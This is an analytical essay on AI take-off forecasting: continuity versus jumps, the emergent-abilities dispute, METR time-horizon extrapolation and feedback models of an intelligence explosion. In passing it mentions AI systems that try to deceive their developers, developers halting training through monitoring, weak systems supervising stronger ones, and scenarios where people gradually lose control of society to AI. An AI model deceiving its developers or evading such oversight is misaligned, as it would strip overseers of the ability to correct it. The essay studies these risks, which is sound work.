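# Continuity and discontinuity in AI take-off forecasts, and scenario methods for correcting bias

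## What continuity, discontinuity and bias mean in AI forecasting

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, and what will happen after that. That level is usually *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. A forecast of when AI will reach such a level is a *timeline*. The *take-off* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or starts to transform the economy. Forecasters arrive at timelines by surveying researchers, pooling many people's predictions on public platforms, estimating how much computing power a human-level system would need, and extrapolating measured trends.

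Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ widely and have moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects them in a review for RAND that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey a year earlier. The 2023 respondents put the full automation of labour at 2116, though the two milestones sound much the same. Between 2020 and early 2026, the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033, though its definition of AGI is easier to meet than most.

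Take-off also has competing definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines its speed by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls decades or centuries slow and minutes to days fast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls take-off slow if economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even this "slow" take-off would be extremely fast by any historical standard.

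A forecast attaches a probability or a date to a claim, and events can count against it. A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, and by itself it carries no probability. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario that follows one path from the AI of 2025 through the automation of AI research. According to Sarma and colleagues, Kokotajlo and colleagues have since moved their median estimates later, towards 2030, which changed their forecast but not the scenario. Readers easily confuse the two because a well-made story feels likely, but a story of ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only a 35% chance of coming true as written. Studies often present several scenarios together as a *scenario set*, and whether the set has the right members is a separate question from whether any one member is probable.

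### Jumps, speed and dates

People who call AI progress "sudden" or "fast" may mean different things. They may mean that progress jumps above its previous trend, that it follows a steep curve (with or without a jump), or that AGI will arrive soon. AI could improve slowly for thirty years and then jump to AGI in a week, which would be a discontinuity on a long timeline. It could also reach AGI in three years by climbing steeply through every intermediate level, without a jump.

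Sammy Martin's essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress, the two ideas writers most often confuse. His example is world output over the last ten thousand years, which fits a hyperbolic curve, one whose growth rate itself keeps rising. Martin calls such growth continuous, even when it becomes enormous, because it follows a single pattern throughout. Discontinuous progress would require a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a sudden jump either in what AI can do or in how quickly its ability improves. It is better to call a lasting change in the rate a *trend break* and reserve *discontinuity* for a jump in the level of ability, since the rate can change without such a jump.

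On this reading, Christiano's "slow" take-off is fast but continuous. He expects AI that can drive perhaps 50% annual growth to arrive years before AI that can drive 100%. Sarma and colleagues correctly describe this view in their main text as extremely rapid but continuous. Their appendix defines slow take-off as continuous, observable progress that may still be faster than exponential, and fast take-off as discontinuous gains that outpace outside observation. Under these definitions, "slow" and "fast" indicate whether there is a jump, so even very rapid progress counts as "slow" if it is continuous.

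Treating these questions as one causes practical problems, because jumps, speed and dates bear on different worries. A jump somewhat before AGI would alarm people, though perhaps too late. Steep, smooth progress would also alarm them, since the world would be visibly changing in strange ways. Slow, smooth progress might alarm nobody, because people get used to each change. The time left to react depends mainly on when AGI arrives, but continuity also helps. If progress passes through every level, there will be nearly general systems that can speed up preparation. A single company or state has the best chance of gaining a decisive lead if a jump comes at AGI or just before it. The chance is smaller if the run-up is smooth but short, because a firm would have to get ahead in the few months it can keep a secret.

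Martin thinks calendar time matters more overall than whether there is a jump in AI capabilities. One of his commenters disagreed, at least for technical research, because jumps determine which methods can work. For example, some researchers hope to keep advanced AI in check by having weaker systems supervise slightly stronger ones. This can work if capabilities grow continuously, even very quickly, but it probably fails if they jump.

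### Steps, slopes and the choice of axis

Jan Kulveit draws two cliffs in *Continuity Assumptions*. One is a mathematical step function, which jumps from one value to another with nothing in between. The other looks the same from a distance but is a very steep slope, so it has intermediate points. For AI, these points would be systems of middling generality, or systems that try to deceive their developers and do it badly. People could learn from such systems before the stakes became extreme.

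A commenter asked Kulveit whether it matters in practice if AI goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in a single step or smoothly over 24 hours. Kulveit thought it did, because anything that learned so quickly would probably have had remarkable predecessors, and developers watching its progress could halt the training partway. The commenter then proposed a harder case, in which someone invents a new algorithm tomorrow that reaches the preschooler's level on its first day of training and superintelligence on its second. This system would have no predecessors, and developers could halt it only if someone had already set up the right monitoring. Kulveit still thought developers might have done so, for instance after a smaller AI disaster. That is possible, but the benefit would then come from the monitoring. Intermediate systems are useful only if they last long enough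 for someone to notice and examine them, so a claim that progress is continuous is not very informative without a time scale.

Past events are also hard to classify. World output may follow one hyperbolic curve, yet the industrial revolution looks sudden on a scale of millennia. One reader of Martin's essay argued that the passage from pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instantaneous on an evolutionary scale, while everything is continuous at the scale of atoms, so perhaps the distinction is not a feature of the world at all. Martin replied that the question is whether events continue an existing trend, which makes the idea more useful for prediction than for understanding the past. He was right to concede this, and the concession leaves a workable definition of a discontinuity as a jump well above or below what the earlier trend on a stated metric implied. Researchers have measured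 the size of such jumps in years of past progress. People can still disagree about which trend is the earlier one. Someone who believes that economic growth is hyperbolic in the long run will see a return to accelerating growth as a continuation, while someone who has fitted a steady rate to recent decades will see a break.

Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what it is measured against. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, but makes no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems take over much of AI research, research effort will surge, and capabilities could leap from one year to the next while staying on trend against effort. Kulveit similarly notes that the jump made by the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero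 looks smaller when plotted against learning effort instead of time. A system that learned to improve itself on fixed hardware would shoot straight up on a chart of ability against computing power, as one of Kulveit's commenters pointed out, though the same rise could look smooth against time. Two forecasters can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about continuity because they measure progress against different things. Progress against calendar time matters most to a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

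### How a metric can produce a jump

The vertical axis matters at least as much. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a system must get every one right. If it succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*⁵⁰.

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 97% | 21.8% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |

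Improving the success rate per step from 90% to 91% adds less than half a percentage point to the success rate on the whole task, while improving it from 98% to 99% adds 24 points. The system itself doesn't change abruptly at 98%, but someone who tests one model at 90% per step and its successor at 99% will see a useless system become a useful one in a single generation. This arithmetic assumes that every error is fatal, and a system that catches and repairs its own mistakes would follow a different curve.

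*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives an even simpler example. A model's underlying score *z* rises gradually with its scale *s*, as *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, but a benchmark records only whether *z* exceeds a pass mark. The recorded result therefore flips from 0 to 1 at a single scale, even though *z* never jumps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

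This arithmetic became central to a long argument about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and wrote that such abilities therefore could not be predicted simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. On tasks such as multi-step reasoning, scores were no better than guessing until models reached a certain scale, then rose well above that level. If abilities arrive this way, it is a serious problem for forecasts based on trends.

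Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo answered in 2023 that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* summarises their work, most of the apparent cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, used either multiple-choice accuracy or exact match. Exact match works like the 50-step task, because it gives credit only when every token (a word or word fragment) of the answer is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues switched to measures that give partial credit, including edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the right one) and the Brier score (the squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the truth). The curves became smoother and more predictable, though they allowed that some genuine discontinuities might exist.

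Later work has found emergent abilities that remain after rescoring. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested models at intermediate points in training and plotted the results against pre-training loss, the error that training reduces. Performance began to improve once loss fell below a certain value, whether measured by accuracy, the probability of the correct choice or the Brier score. This is good evidence that the effect is not purely a result of scoring. However, the results show a point where improvement begins, which is closer to a trend break than to a step.

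*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) comes closer to showing a real discontinuity. It trained models that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary starting point of training, on tasks such as addition. The results fell into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures. To rule out a scoring effect, the paper also used a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, and the clusters remained. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports abrupt changes that coincide across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. However, small models and addition problems are far from general intelligence, and neither result shows that broad ability jumps.

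The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) denies that emergence disappears when the metric changes, and names modular arithmetic and some translation tasks as cases where the jump persists. It also objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as emergent. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, their formula divides the total gain of 85 points by the median step between neighbouring models, 10 points. The result, 8.5, falls below their threshold for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump. Whether jumps are judged to be common therefore depends partly on where researchers set the threshold.

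There is also substantial evidence on the other side. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that Ruan and colleagues could accurately predict the original 2022 cases when they revisited them. Part of the problem had been sparse data, since a smooth curve will look broken when it is drawn from five models spread over many orders of magnitude. The paper also reports a literature search for abilities that went from guesswork to above 90% accuracy in a single step, which found only a few, such as GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems. In the cases it describes, training compute had grown about tenfold or more between one model and the next. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses findings by Lu and colleagues, who deny that the abilities are truly emergent and attribute them to a mix of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from examples in the prompt.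 *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness as contested.

A warning from DeepMind researchers, who on balance favour continuity, may be the most useful point in the dispute for forecasters. People care about metrics that can jump, such as whether a program runs or a proof is correct. Researchers often identify a smooth underlying measure only after they have seen the jump, so its smoothness may partly reflect hindsight. A smooth measure helps a forecaster who can name it in advance and knows how it converts into results. Both conditions hold in the 50-step example, so anyone could have predicted the rise to 60%. Where they don't hold, the jump will be a surprise even if the underlying measure was changing smoothly.

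### Three forms of continuity bias

Critics say that AI forecasting leans towards continuity. This lean is a *continuity bias* only if it is systematic and stronger than the evidence supports. The criticism takes three forms, which need different tests, and one can apply to a forecaster even if the others don't.

One form of bias is poor calibration, in which forecasters put too little probability on jumps. Researchers can test for it by gathering many forecasts with stated probabilities and counting how often the jumps happened. Jumps rated at 2% that happen 10% of the time would show this bias, while a rate of 0.5% would show that forecasters expected too many. The test takes a long time because jumps are rare. Over 50 independent questions, a true rate of 2% produces one jump on average and a true rate of 4% produces two, which is too small a difference to tell the rates apart with confidence.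 Questions about AI are also not independent, since one breakthrough could settle a dozen of them together. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has no resolved forecasts of AGI to score, and that a good record on short-term questions may not carry over to unprecedented events.

Another form of bias is a fault of *coverage*, the range of different futures that a scenario set contains. Scenarios carry no probabilities, so they can't be checked for calibration. Coverage can be checked by sorting the scenarios by whether they contain a jump, on a stated metric and time scale, and comparing the result with the futures that the evidence leaves open. Including a future in one scenario out of four does not give it a 25% probability, and an unlikely future may deserve a place because it would do serious harm if no one had prepared for it. Sarma and colleagues make this case with the example of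 planning for a terrorist attack on the scale of 9/11. Their own review, as they acknowledge, has a gap in its coverage of slower progress. They largely assume that current investment and progress will persist, and they consider sustained stagnation plausible but do not develop it as a scenario.

The remaining form concerns how change is described. A scenario may include a radical change and still describe it as an extension of the present, with new machines in an otherwise familiar world. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises two accounts of "gradual disempowerment" on similar grounds, one by Kasirzadeh and the other by Kulveit and colleagues. In these accounts, people lose control of society to AI bit by bit. Jedlička argues that both extrapolate technical and economic trends while taking today's attitudes for granted. In his reading, their feedback loops only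 make matters worse, and society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects that anticipation of advanced AI could by itself set off conflict abrupt enough to count as a separate discontinuity. He offers his historical parallels as heuristics and does not estimate the probability of such conflict, so he makes a better case that the descriptions are incomplete than that the futures they describe are improbable.

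A reader can test for this fault by listing what must be different by the end of the scenario and checking whether everything that depends on it has changed too. For example, a scenario in which AI does most of the work should include what voters, unions and armies did in the meantime. Scenarios with a sudden jump can fail this test just as badly. Kulveit observes that people who expect a sudden take-off usually picture politics just before it as much like today's, whereas continuous progress would give the world time to become strange first.

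Expecting continuity is not in itself a bias. If jumps are rare, a forecaster should expect trends to continue nearly every time. Suppose that one trend in fifty ends in a jump. A forecaster who gives each trend a 98% chance of continuing is then exactly right, but will still be surprised about once in fifty cases, and that case may well be the one everyone remembers. One such surprise is weak evidence of bias, and a forecaster who responds by giving the next jump a 20% chance makes the forecasts worse. Sarma and colleagues write that extending a trend assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. This limitation of the method becomes a bias when forecasters report only the extended trend and leave out the probability that it will not continue.

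## How trend extrapolation builds continuity into AI timelines

To extrapolate a timeline, a forecaster chooses a metric, fits a curve to its past values, sets a threshold that represents the AI of interest, and finds the date when the curve crosses it. Most forecasters then put an error band around that date. They assume continuity when they fit the curve, though the choice of metric and threshold can change the date just as much. The best-known example comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do.

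### Measuring ability in human working time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's *time horizon*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself usually works much faster. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a second or so, such as picking out the file most likely to hold a password, and the longest take many hours. METR timed professionals on most of them, tested the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

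*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, and 80% horizons are about one fifth as long as 50% horizons.

The shape of this curve affects the measurement before anyone extrapolates. In a March analysis, METR (2026) considered what would happen if Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance would be better than it really was. The formula predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few unexpected failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Other reasonable curves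 lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

### From a curve to a date

When METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line. A straight line on such a scale means exponential growth:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*)

*H*₀ is the horizon at the start, *t* is the time since then, and *D* is the doubling time. The time needed to reach a threshold *M* is therefore

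*t* = *D* × log₂(*M*/*H*₀)

Kwa and colleagues set the threshold at one working month, or 167 hours. They reasoned that new employees become productive after about a month, so a system with this horizon might pick up the background knowledge that a job requires. The threshold refers to software work, so it is narrower than AGI.

In a table published in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. A working month is 10,020 minutes, about 31 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about five times to reach it. The table gives three doubling times, each from a trend fitted from a different start date.

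| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | about 975 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 650 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 440 days | February 2027 |

These figures predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A starting point 20% lower adds a third of a doubling, which delays the dates by one to two months if the doubling times stay the same. The longer horizons of newer models more than offset this. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a corrected horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, less than four doublings from the threshold. From that starting point, the same three rates give February 2028, June 2027 and January 2027.

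The threshold lies well outside the range METR could measure with these tasks. None of them takes a person more than 30 hours, and since May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The meaning of the metric also becomes less clear, because all the tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes a person months involves other people. In a January note on its limitations (METR, 2026), a co-author of the original paper asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon would need a manager's feedback along the way. The tasks cannot settle this, because none involves going back and forth with a person.

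METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. However, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The exponential trend is therefore best supported on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and applying it to research judgement requires a further assumption.

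The technologist Ramez Naam makes a similar complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. His OpenAI data cover only four months at one company, but they let him compare the extrapolation with the work it is supposed to describe, which the benchmark alone does not allow.

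The choice of domain can shift a forecast more than everything in the table. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by sight. If horizons double every 131 days, models would reach the same threshold about two years later in that domain. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about ten more months.

### Errors in the parameters

The formula has two estimated parameters, the starting horizon and the doubling time, and the doubling time affects the forecast date more. The starting horizon is inside a logarithm, so even a large error in it has a modest effect. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, more than a fourfold range. With a doubling time of 131 days, the low end gives January 2028 and the high end gives April 2027, a difference of nine months. The choice of doubling time in the table moves the date by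 17 months.

An independent reanalysis, ErnestScribbler’s *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), supports the idea that METR measures the rate better than the level. It allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including those for tasks that no human tester had finished. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, which is about two months in the example, while the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

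Choosing which period to extrapolate from is harder. Shorter windows give shorter doubling times, which could mean that growth is speeding up steadily, that the rate changed once around 2024, or that the measurements are misleading. The results also depend heavily on the tasks used. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because its estimates for early versions of GPT-4 dropped by a third or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, some of the apparent acceleration in 2025 could be false.

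Human time may also be an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that each tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. The best models crossed the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of their rapid progress then may reflect the uneven scale. The scale probably doesn't explain all rapid progress, because the horizon also doubled about every 113 days beyond the easy range, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later.

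### What the error band leaves out

To put a range around their forecast date, Kwa and colleagues repeated the extrapolation 10,000 times for each source of noise, randomly changing the data each time, such as by dropping some tasks or models and counting others twice. Their 80% interval for a one-month horizon ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. They warned that their plot of these results left out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, which together made up most of their uncertainty. The interval therefore does not mean there is an 80% chance that AI will reach a one-month horizon between those dates.

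More data of the same kind would not fix this. Resampling the past data shows how much the fitted line would differ if METR had tested other tasks or models, but every resample still yields a line with a constant doubling time. The three curves in the table are equally smooth, and none of them allows for a plateau or a new training method in the following year. The band measures the error in the parameters caused by noise in the data, but not the error caused by assuming the wrong kind of curve.

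A change in the process can matter more than the noise. Suppose the horizon doubles every 131 days for a year after November 2025. If the pace then doubles, the horizon reaches one month in April 2027 instead of September 2027. If the pace halves, it reaches one month in June 2028. Both are trend breaks, and an exponential fitted to the first year would match the data very well until the break.

Something like the faster case may have happened at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 reviewing the company's internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in AI research, a feedback the next section covers.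 Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. But if the estimate is about right, a band drawn from data up to October 2025 did not indicate the coming acceleration.

METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the data on models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. METR rejects the logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. That is a sensible way to describe the data so far, but a weaker guide to the future, because the early part of a logistic curve would show no slowing either. METR also points out that when only the early part of a logistic curve is available, tiny differences in the data produce wildly different estimates of its ceiling.

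### Superexponential curves

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, loosens the assumption of a constant rate in its timelines model by allowing the doubling time to shrink. The model forecasts when the *automated coder* will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It plots the time horizon against *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and one parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the one before. If each doubling takes less effort than the last, growth is *superexponential*.

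The argument for such a curve is that AGI would match people at tasks of every length, so it would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential never reaches. If AGI arrives at all, growth must therefore become faster than exponential at some point. The METR co-author calls this a good argument, but it doesn't establish when this change begins or how sharp it will be, both of which a forecaster needs to know.

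A simplified version in calendar time shows why this matters so much. Suppose the first doubling takes *D* days and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before it. Then *n* doublings take

*D* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*)

The table below starts from Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a first doubling of 131 days. A working year is twelve working months.

| Each doubling takes | One working month | 100 working years |
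|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | January 2028 | July 2037 |
| As long as the last | September 2027 | May 2031 |
| 10% less time than the last | May 2027 | October 2028 |

For a threshold of one working month, the three assumptions give dates eight months apart, which is less than the uncertainty from the choice of window. For 100 working years, the dates are almost nine years apart. With *r* = 0.9, infinitely many doublings take a total of 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029. A few years of noisy data can't easily distinguish a doubling time that changes by 10% per doubling, in either direction, from a constant one, and the date depends more on *r* the further away the threshold is.

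The METR co-author criticized the full model because the parameter for how the difficulty of doublings changes can by itself move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and there is little data to fix its value. The model's developers have largely conceded the point. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the method as serviceable but with "huge weaknesses". People disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, which leads to vastly different predictions, and it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

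They responded by adding two other ways to set the threshold. They prefer the one that uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles, then extend that trend until uplift reaches the level expected of an automated coder. An uplift of 1.5, for example, would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after the next. The other method uses revenue. Both are useful checks because uplift and revenue are closer to the outcome of interest than benchmark tasks are. But the uplift method is still an exponential extrapolation, so it replaces one disputed curve with another that has had less scrutiny.

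The forecasters also adjust these models by judgement. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threshold, unlike the doubling time, does not come from a dataset. At a steady four months per doubling, lowering it brings the date forward by about six months on its own.

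In August, Kokotajlo still gave even odds that a *superhuman AI researcher*, a system good enough to replace a company's human researchers, would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* within days of METR's estimate for Anthropic, and all of the forecasters now thought 2027 the likely year, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They were right to take a measured change of pace seriously, though METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is wide enough to support quite different dates. As in this case, forecasters who use a smooth model usually respond to a trend break by refitting the curve and extending the new one just as smoothly.

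A superexponential curve is still continuous. Its growth rate can change, but only by the same proportion at every doubling, so a forecaster who uses one allows for very fast progress but not for a jump, a stall, or a single shift to a new steady rate.

### Timelines based on computing power

Before time horizons existed, the most influential timelines extrapolated computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to a human brain and projected when developers could afford it. As Sarma and colleagues recount, its median date was around 2050, with substantial probability in the 2030s and 2040s. Algorithms and computing budgets then improved faster than Cotra had assumed, and later versions gave an earlier date.

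The procedure is the same as METR's, except that compute replaces time horizon and an estimate based on the brain replaces one working month. The formula for the date also has the same form. If the brain estimate is too low by a factor of ten, compute must double 3.3 more times. This delays the forecast date by about a year and a half if compute keeps growing at its recent rate of four to six times a year, or by almost seven years if it doubles every two years. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several factors of ten, so Sarma and colleagues are right that modest changes in the biological assumptions shift the forecast by decades.

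The resulting probability distribution is wide, mostly because of uncertainty about parameters such as the size of the threshold and the growth of spending. Within each run of the model, hardware prices, budgets and algorithms still follow smooth paths, so the width can give a false impression that the forecast has allowed for surprises. A sudden algorithmic discovery that made brain-scale computation unnecessary would fall outside what the model can represent, as would a war that cut off the supply of chips. The model would also fail if enough compute did not yield AGI, a premise that Sarma and colleagues describe as assumed and not demonstrated.

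Compute-based models assume less than METR's does about how AI's abilities change before compute reaches the threshold. Their smooth curve describes only compute, so abilities could rise steadily as it approaches the threshold, or stay mediocre and then leap. Someone who expects a jump in capability can therefore accept Cotra's method, and even her date, while another reader of the same forecast may imagine a gradual approach that the model doesn't imply.

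### The case for extrapolating anyway

The simplest defence of extrapolation is that other people can check it. Anyone who thinks a doubling time of 131 days is too short can put in 196 and see the date move by ten months. Critics can also dispute the threshold or the metric, because both are stated. They can't check an expert's forecast of a breakthrough "within ten years" in this way, because the expert hasn't stated how large the break would be, what would cause it or why it would come by then.

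An extrapolation also gives predictions for dates long before its final one. In early 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. At the seven-month doubling time that METR published that March, the horizon should have reached roughly three and a half hours by February 2026. METR measured about twelve, or seven without the publicly available tasks. The long-run rate was clearly too slow, and forecasters could see this within a year and shorten the doubling time. Forecasters can test scenarios the same way if the writers include numbers, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) showed by scoring their own in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

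Defenders of extrapolation add that trends have a better record than stories about breaks. Sarma and colleagues point to Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and to the regular improvement of language models as developers added compute. These are real successes, but people remember Moore's law because it lasted, and a fair test would include forgotten trends too. A better argument is that breaks are hard to forecast. A forecaster has to predict when a break will come and in which direction, and one who predicts a break every year will be wrong in most years even if a break eventually comes. A trend is therefore a hard forecast to beat for the next year or two. Its advantage shrinks over longer periods because the formula stays the same while the chance that something changes the underlying process grows.

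Forecasters can also compare several trends, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that agreement between them should raise confidence. Comparing trends helps guard against measurement errors, since a flaw in METR's tasks would not affect figures on computing power or revenue. It is much less helpful if the process driving the trends changes. Growth in benchmark scores, time horizons and training compute has depended on the same surge of investment, so all three would probably slow together if the money stopped.

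## How feedback models produce a fast take-off without a jump

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend take the pace of AI research as given. But if AI systems do part of that research, better systems speed it up, which brings still better systems sooner. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, call the rapid rise in capabilities that might follow an *intelligence explosion*. In the classic version of this feedback loop, AI improves only the software behind AI, such as algorithms and training methods, while the stock of chips stays the same. In wider versions, AI also improves chip design and production.

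Many people call this loop *recursive self-improvement*, but they disagree about what the term means. According to a note by two METR researchers (2026), some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that runs without people. A small equation shows why these three have very different consequences.

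### The simplest feedback equation

Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much a fixed amount of computing power can achieve, and let *R* be all the research input so far. Assume that

*S* = *R*^*r*

The exponent *r* is the number of times software *S* doubles when cumulative research *R* doubles. With a constant number of human researchers, *R* grows by the same amount each year, so the percentage growth rate of *S* falls whatever the value of *r*.

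Automation changes this. Once AI does all the research, better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips, so research input arrives at a rate proportional to *S*:

d*R*/d*t* = *cS*

Here *c* is a constant. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives the growth rate of software:

(1/*S*) d*S*/d*t* = *cr* × *S*^(1 − 1/*r*)

Each time *S* doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(1 − 1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table uses illustrative values to show three cases, all with a first doubling of four months.

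| *r* | Length of successive doublings, in months | Software after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 68 times the starting level |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8 times |
| 0.5 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 4 times |

Doubling software doubles the rate of research, but each doubling takes more research than the last because ideas get harder to find. If *r* is above 1, the extra research more than makes up for the extra difficulty, and growth accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, the two cancel and growth is exponential. Below 1, the loop still helps, but the growth rate keeps falling, and at 0.5 software grows only linearly.

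With *r* = 2, the doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 4/(1 − 0.707), or about 14 months. The equation reaches infinity at that point, which is impossible in reality, so it must stop being accurate earlier. Until then, software passes through every intermediate level without a jump, which makes this a pure case of fast continuous take-off. The tenth doubling takes just over five days, so there would be hardly any time to study the intermediate systems.

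### Davidson's model and Forethought's estimates

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, brought the economist's version of this idea into AI forecasting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the report as an early formal model of take-off. Davidson started with the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive work, the same kind of threshold that Cotra used in *Biological Anchors*. He added a lower threshold for an AI that can do 20% of that work, weighted by economic value, and defined take-off as the time between crossing the two.

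Effective compute in the model rises with spending, better chips and better algorithms. As it rises, AI automates a growing share of tasks, including hardware and software research, which makes effective compute rise faster. Davidson's median estimate for the length of the take-off was about three years.

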